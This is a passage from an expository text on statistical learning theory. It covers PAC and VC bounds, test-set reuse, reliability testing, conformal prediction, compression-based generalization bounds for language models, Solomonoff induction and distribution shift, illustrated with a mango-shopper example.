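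The *union bound* corrects for this. The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. For M hypotheses fixed in advance, the chance that any test result is off by more than ε is therefore at most 2M exp(−2ε²N), and the sample size becomes

N = ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²)

Comparing 1,000 hypotheses on the same test set, with the same margin and confidence as before, takes about 53,000 examples, and comparing a million takes about 87,500. The required number of examples grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of M, the number of hypotheses.

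The same reasoning works for training data if the hypothesis class is finite, since training is a choice among the hypotheses in the class. Fewer examples are enough if the target function belongs to the class, as in Valiant's original setting for probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives a short proof:

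1. Call a hypothesis bad if its true risk is above ε. It labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent examples all correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^m.
2. The class H contains |H| hypotheses, so at most |H| are bad. By the union bound, the probability that any bad hypothesis fits all m examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m.
3. This is at most δ if m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ).

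With a sample of that size, any hypothesis in the class that fits all the examples probably has a true risk of at most ε, however the learner found it. For example, suppose the good mangoes are exactly those inside one of the roughly 25.5 million rectangles with edges at multiples of 0.01. With about 400 mangoes, the shopper can be 95% confident that any of these rectangles that fits her sample misclassifies at most 5% of mangoes. A grid twice as fine has about 16 times as many rectangles but needs only about 55 more mangoes.

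No finite sample is enough if ε or δ has to be zero. Aaronson also points out that the theorem doesn't give a way to find a hypothesis that fits. For some classes, such as certain kinds of grammar, an efficient method of finding one would break widely used codes such as RSA. A learner might therefore have enough data to identify a good hypothesis but no feasible way to compute it.

### Infinite classes and VC dimension

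If the edges of a rectangle can be anywhere, the class is infinite and |H| is no longer useful. But many of these rectangles give the same labels to every mango in the sample, so counting them separately is wasteful. Lin gives a simple example of this double counting. A hypothesis and its reverse, which gives every input the opposite label, have misleading test results on exactly the same samples, so the union bound needs to count the pair only once.

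Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a way to measure how many different labellings a class can produce. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points, some hypothesis in the class gives exactly those labels. The *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters.

Aaronson's example is the class of intervals on a line. Suppose the shopper uses softness alone and calls a mango good if its softness falls in some interval. Take two mangoes with softness 0.3 and 0.6:

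| Interval | Mango at 0.3 | Mango at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | good | not good |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | not good | good |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | good | good |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | not good | not good |

All four labellings are possible, so the class shatters this pair. It cannot shatter any three points, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. Its VC dimension is therefore 2, although it contains infinitely many intervals. The VC dimension is 3 for straight lines in the mango square and infinite for polynomial curves of every degree taken together.

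A finite VC dimension keeps the number of labellings small. With 200 mangoes of different softness, intervals can produce only 20,101 of the 2²⁰⁰ possible labellings. As the sample grows, the number of labellings grows only like a power of the sample size, while the exponential term in Hoeffding's inequality shrinks much faster. A union bound over labellings therefore works for large enough samples. (The full proof compares the sample with an imagined second one, so that only finitely many points matter.)

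Sterkenburg and colleagues call a sample representative if the empirical risk of every hypothesis in the class is within ε of its true risk. A class has the *uniform convergence* property if, for any ε and δ, there is one sample size that gives a representative sample with probability at least 1 − δ under every distribution. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that, for classification with two labels, a class has this property exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

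Uniform convergence justifies empirical risk minimization. As before, let e be the hypothesis in the class with the lowest empirical risk and c the one with the lowest true risk. Write R for true risk and S for empirical risk. On a representative sample,

R(e) ≤ S(e) + ε ≤ S(c) + ε ≤ R(c) + 2ε

The first and last steps hold because the sample is representative, and the middle step holds because e minimizes empirical risk over the class. The learner therefore does almost as well as the best hypothesis in the class without knowing which one that is.

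The VC dimension of a neural network depends on its size, in particular on the number of weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that modern networks are so large that bounds based on the VC dimension become vacuous, although the networks often predict well. One response is to use bounds based on the length of a hypothesis's description. Another is to test the network on a fresh sample, since Hoeffding's inequality applies to a fixed network of any size.

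### Why a small gap does not mean a small error

Uniform convergence limits the generalization gap, the difference between true risk and empirical risk, but a hypothesis with a small gap can still have a high true risk. Suppose a class contains a single hypothesis, "every mango is good", and 45% of mangoes are bad. With 18,400 training examples, the empirical risk is probably within one point of 45%, so the gap is small even though the hypothesis is nearly useless. A network with no training errors and a true risk of 3% has a larger gap, three points, so ranking the two by gap would favor the worse one.

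When the gap is small, the training error is reliable, so a learner can usually detect underfitting. The remedy is a richer class, but its margin ε is larger for the same sample.

Vapnik's *structural risk minimization* handles this trade-off formally. The learner lists several classes in advance, such as lines, quadratic curves and cubic curves, and divides δ among them so that all the bounds probably hold at once. It then picks the hypothesis with the lowest sum of empirical risk and the margin for its class. In an invented example, the best line has an empirical risk of 0.11 and a margin of 0.10, and the best cubic has 0.08 and 0.16. The learner picks the line over the cubic because its bound is 0.21 rather than 0.24. The lowest bound is small only if one of the listed classes contains a good approximation to the target.

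### Reusing a test set

Developers often test a model, adjust it in response to the score, and test it again. As *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains, the choice of model then depends on the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly. This is true even if the developers never see the test examples.

An artificial case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose fair coin tosses determine the labels of all examples, including 10,000 in a test set, so every hypothesis has a true accuracy of 50%. A developer submits 999 hypotheses that guess at random and receives their test scores. She reverses every hypothesis that scored below 50% and combines all 999 by majority vote. The hypotheses now agree with about 50.4% of the test labels on average, and combining these small advantages gives the vote a test accuracy of about 60%. Its true accuracy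 is still 50%. If she had fixed 1,000 hypotheses in advance, all their scores would have been within 2.3 percentage points of their true accuracy, with 95% confidence.

The union bound still holds if it covers every hypothesis she might have ended up with. She used each score to decide whether to reverse a hypothesis, so up to 2⁹⁹⁹ different votes were possible. With that many hypotheses, the margin is about 19 points, which is more than the score's 10-point error.

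A test set can support more uses if each use reveals less about it. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed this idea in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their algorithm, Thresholdout, lets an analyst do anything with the training data but controls access to the held-out data. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a model's error rate. If its averages on the two data sets are close, Thresholdout returns the training average, which reveals very little about the held-out set. Otherwise it returns the held-out average with random noise added. Their experiment on synthetic data illustrated the danger of reusing an ordinary held-out set and how Thresholdout avoids it.

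*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) mentions a related algorithm by Blum and Hardt for competition leaderboards. It works because a leaderboard only has to track the best score so far, not every submission's score. In the coin-toss case, most of the developer's 999 submissions would not have beaten the best earlier score, so she would not have learned which of them to reverse.

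Reusing a test sample can do less harm in practice than in the worst case. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews several explanations. One is that the models people submit in real projects tend to make similar predictions, so one is less likely to beat another by luck. Another is that tests with many possible labels are harder to exploit than tests with two. Both explanations depend on the models or the task, so anyone relying on them has to check that they hold.

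### Failures too rare to appear in a test

In some uses, an estimate within one percentage point is far too coarse. A margin of one in a million would take about 1.8 trillion examples by Hoeffding's inequality. If the system never fails during the test, a simpler calculation needs far fewer. A system that fails independently on each trial with probability p gets through n trials without failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

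p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because a higher rate would give a failure-free run a probability below 5%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. If one of the n trials fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider aircraft control and similar uses, where the required probability of failure can be one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. That corresponds to an average of about ten billion hours between failures. They calculate how long testers would expect to wait for a single failure:

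| Copies under test | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such systems. A failure-free demonstration at 95% confidence would take about three times the durations in the table.

Faster testing helps in unusual cases. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's figure falls to 16 days. But flight control software typically handles ten or more inputs a second, and testers also have to work out whether each answer is right.

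Another idea is to extrapolate from how much a program improves as its bugs are fixed. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to these figures and calculated that, if it continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target. The last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to find.

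Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. After 40 failures in a command and control system they analysed, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times the estimate at that point. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

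They conclude that no method available in 1993 could show that complex software met such strict targets, even when combined with other evidence such as good engineering practice. In their view, this doesn't make the targets pointless. Even at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They add that the test inputs have to be statistically representative of the inputs in use, and that a fix can introduce a new fault, so confidence in a repaired program requires another long run without failure. Retrained models have the same problem as repaired programs. A retrained model is a new hypothesis, so its predecessor's tests without failure do not count towards the 3/n bound.

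### Conformal prediction

A test sample can also be used to attach a margin of error to individual predictions. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), does this for any model. Suppose a model predicts birth weight from ultrasound measurements, and a hospital wants ranges that contain the true weight 90% of the time. In the simplest version, it takes 99 births that the model did not train on and proceeds as follows:

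1. For each birth, compute the absolute difference between predicted and actual weight.
2. Sort the 99 differences and take the 90th smallest. Suppose that it is 350 grams.
3. For the next baby, report the model's prediction plus or minus 350 grams.

The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 100 births is equally probable. This is weaker than the i.i.d. assumption and also holds, for example, for draws without replacement from a fixed set of records. Under exchangeability, the new baby's difference is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking (ignoring ties). It is therefore among the 90 smallest with probability 90/100, and in that case the reported range contains the true weight. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model produces wide ranges.

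The 90% is an average over cases. Suppose one baby in ten is premature and the model predicts these babies' weights poorly. The ranges might contain the true weight for 98% of the other babies but only 18% of the premature ones, and the average would still be 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%. A doctor who knows that a particular baby is premature should not put 90% confidence in its range. The hospital could collect separate calibration data for premature babies, which would restore the 90% for that group on average. But it cannot keep dividing the cases until each group contains one baby. Statisticians have proved that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% at every value of a continuous input and also keep its ranges usefully narrow.

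The 90% is also an average over the sets of calibration births that the hospital might have collected. With 99 i.i.d. calibration births, the long-run coverage for any one set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. More calibration births reduce this variation but not the difference between groups.

### Whether the i.i.d. assumption is circular

These guarantees all depend on an assumption about how the examples are generated, usually that they are i.i.d. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, argue that a derivation from this assumption is circular when the target is a true probability. By their definition, a machine learns a true probability only if its estimates converge to that probability and the machine can derive this convergence from axioms, definitions and the recorded data. No finite record implies that the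 examples are i.i.d., so a derivation that assumes they are does not meet the definition.

Their argument for circularity can be put in terms of forecasting rain:

1. In PAC learning, the error is the probability that the hypothesis differs from the target. If the target is the true probability of rain, the machine errs on each day when its forecast differs from that probability.
2. Nobody observes the true probability. Rain is possible whether it was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, so the weather record does not settle on which days the machine erred.
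3. To compute its error, the machine would have to sort the days by their true probability. The assumption of identical distribution makes this unnecessary, because it implies that all the sampled days have the same one.
4. But this is a claim about the target, which is what the machine was supposed to learn.

Step 3 seems mistaken. If a coin toss each night sets the next day's chance of rain to either 0.3 or 0.9, these chances are i.i.d. but take two different values. Kim and Kang also treat the machine's ability to compute its error as part of the definition of PAC learning, but the definition only requires the error to be small with high probability. Hoeffding's inequality holds even though the shopper never computes the true risk of her line.

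Forecasters can also learn something about accuracy without observing true probabilities. Let p be the true probability of rain, q the forecast, and the outcome 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. The expected squared difference between forecast and outcome is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term is the same for every forecaster, so a lower expected score means a forecast closer to the truth. Under the i.i.d. assumption, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average score, since each score lies between 0 and 1. Kim and Kang are right, however, that how close the best forecaster is to the truth cannot be determined from the average score, because p(1 − p) is unknown.

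They are also right that data alone cannot establish the i.i.d. assumption. But a theorem still gives a conditional guarantee that if the examples are i.i.d., the test result for a fixed hypothesis is probably close to its true risk. The assumption does not settle the true risk, which could still be 0.01 or 0.5, and the test data provide the evidence for one over the other. Aaronson interprets the PAC theorem this way, as describing a class of situations in which induction works with high probability. Kim and Kang themselves acknowledge the theorem's great practical value for calculating sample sizes.

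Kim and Kang's own example of successful learning doesn't extend to new cases either. It concerns the probability of a sentence in a finite "ideal corpus" of everything people have said or written up to some date. A machine with the whole corpus can find this probability by counting, though Kim and Kang note that no real machine has the whole corpus. They leave sentences that have never occurred as an open problem.

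People can sometimes make the i.i.d. assumption true by design. In Lin's stock market example, the 100 test days were chosen at random, so Hoeffding's inequality applies however the market behaved. From the 80 successes, we can say with 95% confidence that the rule held on between 66% and 94% of all trading days in those ten years. Similarly, a bank could pick 18,400 of its past loans at random and estimate a fixed model's error rate on the whole archive to within one percentage point.

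But random sampling requires an existing population. The bank cannot sample next year's loans, so it can apply the estimate to them only by assuming that they will resemble the archive. Aaronson considers this assumption the most serious drawback of the PAC model. The model fits a student who prepares for an exam with last year's problems, but not a physicist who predicts phenomena unlike any observed before.

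## Compression theory: when a short hypothesis can be trusted on new data

In the sample-size formula for a finite class, the number of hypotheses appears only as a logarithm. In base 2, that logarithm is the number of bits needed to pick one hypothesis from a numbered list of the class. So the fewer bits we need to describe a hypothesis that fits the data, the fewer examples we need to trust it.

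### How a language model compresses text

The Allen Institute for AI has published the weights and training data of its OLMo 2 language models, so anyone can compare the size of a model with the size of its training data. The version with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The institute trained it on about 4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 16 terabytes of text, over a thousand times the size of the model. The weights are a lossy summary of this text, so although the model may reproduce some passages word for word, nobody can recover all 16 terabytes from it.

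A language model can also help to store text exactly. It gives a probability to every possible next token, and arithmetic coding turns these probabilities into a code that uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a token with probability p. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. A receiver with the same model can decode the text. The total length of the code is about the model's *log loss* on the text, in bits, so training a model to lower its log loss also shortens the code.

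But the receiver also needs the model. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2024) used a model with 70 billion weights to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 8% of its size. The weights take up about 140 gigabytes, so sending the original text would take less data than sending the compressed text and the weights. Guarantees about new data must similarly count the length of the hypothesis.

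### The Occam bound

Anselm Blumer and colleagues made this precise in *Occam's Razor* (1987). Suppose somebody fixes a class of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses before seeing any data, so 1,000 bits are enough to name any of them. A learner then finds one that fits 14,000 i.i.d. examples perfectly. Aaronson's proof for finite classes applies here. Any given hypothesis with true risk of 5% or more fits all the examples with probability at most 0.95¹⁴⁰⁰⁰, which is about 2⁻¹⁰³⁶. By the union bound, the probability that any such hypothesis in the class fits them all is at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰³⁶ = 2⁻³⁶, or about one in 70 billion.

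The learner can therefore be far more than 99% confident that the true risk is below 5%. For 99% confidence, about 13,600 examples would do. (The formula in the previous section gives 13,955 because it rounds in the safe direction.)

For a description of ℓ bits and m examples, the same calculation guarantees a true risk below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

m × log₂(1/(1 − ε)) ≥ ℓ + log₂(1/δ)

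With 14,000 examples and 99% confidence, this gives:

| Length of description | Upper bound on true risk |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.5% |
| 1,000 bits | 4.9% |
| 5,000 bits | 22% |
| 10,000 bits | 39% |
| 14,000 bits | 50% |

Writing down 14,000 labels takes 14,000 bits if each label has two possible values. A hypothesis as long as this list gets an error bound of at least 50%, no better than a coin toss. The bound falls below 50% once the description is seven bits shorter than the list, so the hypothesis has to compress the labels before the theorem gives any reason to trust it.

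### Why the code has to come first

The union bound has to cover every hypothesis the learner could have chosen, so the code, which assigns a string of bits to each hypothesis, cannot depend on the sample. Suppose coin tosses determine 14,000 labels, and a learner stores them all in a lookup table and then adopts a code in which the single bit 0 stands for that table. With ℓ = 1, the formula would give a true risk below 0.04%, but the table is wrong about new inputs half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues mention that students new to learning theory often make a similar mistake when they choose a class that contains only the function they have just fitted.

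A code fixed in advance does not have to favour hypotheses that people find simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a small class made entirely of complicated functions would have the same guarantees. Such a class could contain 2¹⁰⁰⁰ random lookup tables, for example. Conversely, a class can look simple and still be too rich. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension.

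The bound works because 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses can produce only a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of labels, so a perfect fit is very unlikely to be luck. The theorem does not guarantee that any hypothesis in the class will fit. People use codes for short formulas or programs rather than random tables because they expect one of those formulas or programs to fit.

### Keeping only a few examples

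In 1986, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth found another way in which compression leads to learning. In a *sample compression scheme*, the learner keeps a few of its examples and reconstructs the hypothesis from them. Suppose the good mangoes are exactly those inside some rectangle in the square of colour and softness. The shopper draws the smallest rectangle around the good mangoes in her sample, and she can reconstruct it from at most four of them, one for each edge.

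Suppose she has tasted 200 mangoes and the rectangle depends only on numbers 3, 17, 58 and 121. The other 196 had no influence on it, so they serve as a fresh test. A rectangle with a true risk of ε or more would pass this test with probability at most (1 − ε)¹⁹⁶. The shopper did not pick the four positions in advance, so she has to apply the union bound to all possible choices, about 66 million. At 95% confidence, her rectangle's true risk is at most about 10%. The bound holds even though the class of rectangles is infinite.

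The intuition, as Reyzin explains in *Unprovability comes to machine learning*, is that if a learner can always compress samples labelled by functions from some family, the family cannot be very complex and is therefore learnable. For classification with two labels, Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff proved a converse: every class with a finite VC dimension has a compression scheme of some fixed size.

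### Minimum description length and PAC-Bayes

With noisy labels, a short hypothesis will usually make some errors. Jorma Rissanen's principle of *minimum description length*, from 1978, is to choose the hypothesis that minimizes

bits to describe the hypothesis + bits to describe the data with its help

Suppose a code describes the shopper's line in 30 bits. The line mislabels 22 of her 200 mangoes, and recording which ones takes about 104 more bits, for a total of about 134. A wiggly curve that takes 90 bits to describe and mislabels ten mangoes has a total of about 152. Both totals are below the 200 bits needed to list the labels directly, and the principle favours the line because its total is smaller.

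Combining the code with Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

true risk ≤ empirical risk + √((ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

where ℓ is its length in bits. (No description may be the beginning of another, or there would be too many short ones.) At 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.35 for the line and 0.45 for the curve. Neither is impressive, but 200 examples are not many.

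*PAC-Bayes* bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, replace the code with a probability distribution P over hypotheses, again fixed before seeing the data. The learner returns a second distribution, Q, and draws a hypothesis from it for each prediction. In a common version of the bound, the average true risk under Q is at most

average empirical risk + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m)

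KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P. If Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis with prior probability 2^(−ℓ), the term equals ℓ ln 2, as in the previous formula. It can be smaller when many similar hypotheses do about equally well. Small changes to a network's weights often hardly affect its predictions, so Q can be spread over a whole region of weights, which takes fewer bits to specify than a single point. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this to get an error bound of about 16% for a network that sorts handwritten digits into two groups. Its measured test error was about 3%. The bound is loose, but bounds based on the VC dimension were vacuous for networks of this kind.

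### Bounds for language models

Lotfi and colleagues (2024) extended this approach in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, using a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. At 16 bits each, the weights take up about 2 billion bits, or about 250 bits for each of the roughly eight million training documents, which is far too many for a useful bound. Lotfi and colleagues therefore trained only a small set of numbers, from which a fixed procedure computes the changes to all the weights, and stored those numbers in few bits. This gave an upper bound of about 12 bits of log loss per token on new documents, compared with a loss of 15.6 bits for guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens.

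*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), by the same group, obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights. It counted tokens instead of documents, which gives a far larger sample, without assuming that the tokens are independent. But the resulting bound covers the expected loss on new next tokens drawn after passages already in the training text, not the loss on new documents.

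*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi et al., 2025) shows that such bounds on the generalization gap shrink as models grow, even when the number of weights per token of training text stays the same. They shrink because larger models' losses vary less and because these models lose less accuracy when their weights are stored in fewer bits.

If documents are i.i.d., a bound of 12 bits against 15.6 proves that the model has learned something that carries over to new text. The bound is far too loose to show that the model is good enough for a particular use. Anyone who only wants to know the loss on new documents would do better to test the model on a fresh sample. Compression bounds are more interesting as a possible explanation of why large models generalize.

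### Networks that fit their data perfectly

That question became pressing in 2017, when Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in standard image data with random ones. Popular networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but their test error was high because the labels had no relation to the images. With the real labels, the same networks had low error on both the training and the test images, and they still did well when the researchers switched off the usual forms of regularization.

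Uniform convergence cannot explain *benign interpolation*, the term Sterkenburg and colleagues use for a perfect fit that does no harm. If a class is rich enough to fit random labels, the gap between its training error and its true risk can be very large. Assuming that training reaches only a small part of the class does not solve the problem because, as they explain, a small part could not have fit the random labels either.

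Noisy labels make the puzzle harder. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong at random, in both the training data and later data. A network that fits every training label has an empirical risk of 0, but no hypothesis can have a true risk below 10%. The gap is therefore at least 10 percentage points, however many training examples there are, and no valid upper bound on it can be smaller.

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) suggest how such a fit can be harmless. In the linear models they studied, the learned function is the sum of a smooth part, which is useful for prediction, and a spiky part, which fits the noise. For the shopper, this would be a sensible boundary plus a tiny spike at each mango whose label disagrees with it. The next mango is unlikely to land on a spike. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that test error can fall, rise and then fall again as a class grows, peaking around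 the point where the class is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. A larger class may do better because it contains smoother functions that also fit.

Description length can distinguish real labels from random ones, which the VC dimension cannot. CIFAR-10, a common set of labelled photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten categories. Recording 50,000 random labels takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that fits them almost certainly has no description much shorter than that. A network that fits the real labels might have a much shorter description.

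*Overfitting has a limitation* (Suzuki and Wang, 2025) bounds the generalization gap using the *Rényi entropy* of the data instead of any property of the model. This entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over possible examples. The bound holds for any algorithm that ignores the order of its training examples. It grows exponentially with the entropy, and random labels increase the entropy. But if there are N possible examples, all equally likely, the exponential of the entropy is N, so the learner needs about N training examples. This seems too many to explain why learning succeeds on photographs, which hardly ever repeat exactly.

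### Whether simplicity explains the success

Goldblum and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks and real data both tend toward simplicity, measured by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Part of their evidence is that even language models with random weights tend to generate low-complexity sequences. Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that benign interpolation needs only a flexible class of functions, training that requires a good fit, and a preference for simpler functions among those that fit.

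Experimental evidence supports the preference. Mingard and colleagues (2025) gave random weights to small networks that compute yes-or-no functions. The probability of getting a particular function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is an estimate of the function's complexity from a compression algorithm. For linear models, researchers have also proved that a standard training method picks the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit the training data.

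Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that such preferences may exist but deny that they explain good generalization. In the classical theory, theorems link the simplicity of a *class* of hypotheses to a small generalization gap. The newer accounts rely on the simplicity of an individual hypothesis, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual hypotheses. They add that how simple a hypothesis is depends on the language used to describe it. In their view, calling a preference for small weights "Occam's razor" presents a substantial assumption about the world as a familiar rule of method.

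They consider several ways to defend the assumption. One is to claim that the world is simple, which they find hard to believe as a general claim. Another is to say that people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. A third is to defend the preference one domain at a time, as Batterman and Woodward (2025) do for photographs, which have particular statistical regularities that networks are good at exploiting. There is some empirical support for arguing domain by domain. Teney and colleagues (2025) found that the bias of standard networks suits image classification but not some other tasks, such as learning from tables.

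The Occam bound gives each hypothesis its own guarantee based on its length. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that compression bounds of the PAC-Bayes kind are tight only if the hypotheses that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code. The bounds therefore do not explain why short hypotheses fit real data. This matters less for verification. If a developer fixes a code, finds a short hypothesis that fits and has i.i.d. examples, the bound holds whether or not anyone knows why the hypothesis was short. To expect the same success on the next problem, the developer has to assume that the next target will also be short in that code.

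### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff tried in 1964 to avoid choosing a restricted class by including everything a computer can compute. His predictor, which Leonid Levin later put on a rigorous footing, forecasts a sequence of bits one at a time by combining the forecasts of all possible programs. A program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so short programs count for more. The combined probability of a sequence x is

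M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓᵢ) νᵢ(x)

where νᵢ(x) is the probability that program i gives to x. This sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. The log loss of M is therefore at most ℓᵢ bits higher than that of program i, on every sequence and however long it runs. Against a rival of 1,000 bits, M loses at most 1,000 bits in total, or an average of 0.001 bits per prediction over a million predictions.

This guarantee does not require i.i.d. data and holds even if an adversary chooses the sequence. But it is relative, so if every program predicts the sequence badly, M may too.

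The lengths ℓᵢ depend on the programming language. In the modulo-19 example, f₁(x) = x is shorter than the cubic f₂ in ordinary notation, but a language could have a one-letter command for f₂. An interpreter written in one general-purpose language can run programs written in another, so changing the language lengthens a program by at most a constant, the length of the interpreter. That constant can be arbitrarily large, and for a short sequence it can matter more than the data.

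M also cannot be computed. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a simple version of an argument by Hilary Putnam. Take any computable predictor and build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor loses at least one bit every time. But a program that runs the predictor and does the same calculation would forecast this sequence perfectly, so the predictor cannot predict about as well as every program in the long run. M can, so it is not computable. A computer can produce approximations that converge to M's forecasts, but nobody can tell in general how close they are.

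### Induction relative to available information

In September 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues proposed a way to choose the language. They measure how accessible a piece of information is from an *information vantage point*, meaning everything the predictor can already consult. The text of *Hamlet* is long to write out, but someone with an internet connection can get it with a short download command. Similarly, if a predictor can look up existing software and data, any program that uses them has a short description, and so does any other available programming language.

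Let q stand for all this background information and M^q for the version of Solomonoff's predictor that can consult it. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that for any rival program p and any data x,

log loss of M^q − log loss of p ≤ information about x in p but not in q + constant

The constant depends only on the basic computer in the definition. If a rival beats M^q on next year's share prices by a million bits, its code must have contained about a million bits of information about those prices that q lacked. It can also be proved that no small program can create such information, even with random numbers. Bounding a rival's advantage by this information is better than bounding it by program length, because a program can contain a lot of irrelevant material that gives it no advantage.

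Ebtekar and colleagues agree with Goldblum's group that real data have low-complexity structure, but ask what the complexity is relative to. They also object that past success cannot justify the preference, because the counting result applies to learning from earlier problems too. They claim that no realistic alternative to M^q will be much better, not that M^q will be accurate. They say the evidence that current AI systems resemble M^q is preliminary.

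Sterkenburg's criticism dates from March 2026 and concerns the original theory, but much of it carries over:

- Every computable approximation loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive.
- For any actual learning method, someone can choose a universal computer that makes it count as an approximation, so describing AI systems in this way explains little.
- As practical advice, "approximate Solomonoff induction" amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

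The vantage point partly addresses the worry that the choice of language is arbitrary, because what information somebody has is at least partly a matter of fact. It does not help with computability. Ebtekar and colleagues assume unlimited computing time and set aside the trade-off between time and data. Their theorem therefore gives no bound for a particular trained model, and a developer who wants such a bound still has to choose a code or draw a test sample.

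### Learnability that nobody can prove

In some cases mathematicians cannot establish whether learning is possible. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, in *Learnability can be undecidable* (2019), consider how to choose the website advertisement whose audience visits most often, without knowing who will visit. They represent visitors as points between 0 and 1, and the learner has to find a finite set of points with nearly the highest possible probability. They prove that whether this can be done depends on a form of compression, in which the learner keeps a few sample points and uses them to reconstruct a finite set that contains the whole sample. If visitors were whole numbers, the learner could keep only the largest, n, and return all the numbers from 0 to n. For points between 0 and 1, whether such a scheme exists depends on the size of the infinite set of these points, which the standard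 axioms of mathematics do not settle. Caro (2021), in *Undecidability of Learnability*, extends the problem to ordinary PAC learning. He constructs a class that is learnable exactly when a given system of axioms is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. He also shows that no program can decide for every computable class whether it is learnable, which work from 1999 already implied. These results do not affect classes with a known VC dimension, such as lines and rectangles, and Reyzin notes that the advertising result may have no practical importance.

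## Theory of changed conditions: what can be certified when future data differ

Nearly all the guarantees described so far require future examples to come from the same distribution as past ones. But hospitals buy new scanners and fruit sellers change suppliers, so developers want to know what they can still establish when the data change. They often have labelled examples from the old conditions but only unlabelled inputs from the new ones, because labels cost more. For example, the mango shopper can squeeze every mango at a new stall, but she has to buy and eat one to learn its label.

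### Covariate shift and label shift

Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each output given the input stays the same. Under *label shift*, the mix of outputs changes, but the probability of each input given the output stays the same.

Suppose the shopper records only whether a mango is soft. Last season half of the mangoes were soft, and 90% of the soft ones and 30% of the hard ones were good. She predicts that soft mangoes are good and hard ones are not. Last season this was right for 90% of the soft mangoes and 70% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. This season 70% of the mangoes are soft, and she has not tasted any.

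The seller may have ordered more soft mangoes. If soft and hard mangoes are each as likely to be good as before, this is covariate shift, and her rule's accuracy is now 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% = 84%.

Or the harvest may have been better. Last season 60% of all mangoes were good, and 75% of the good ones and 12.5% of the bad ones were soft. If good and bad mangoes are each soft as often as before, this is label shift, and the share of good mangoes, g, has to satisfy

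0.75g + 0.125(1 − g) = 0.7

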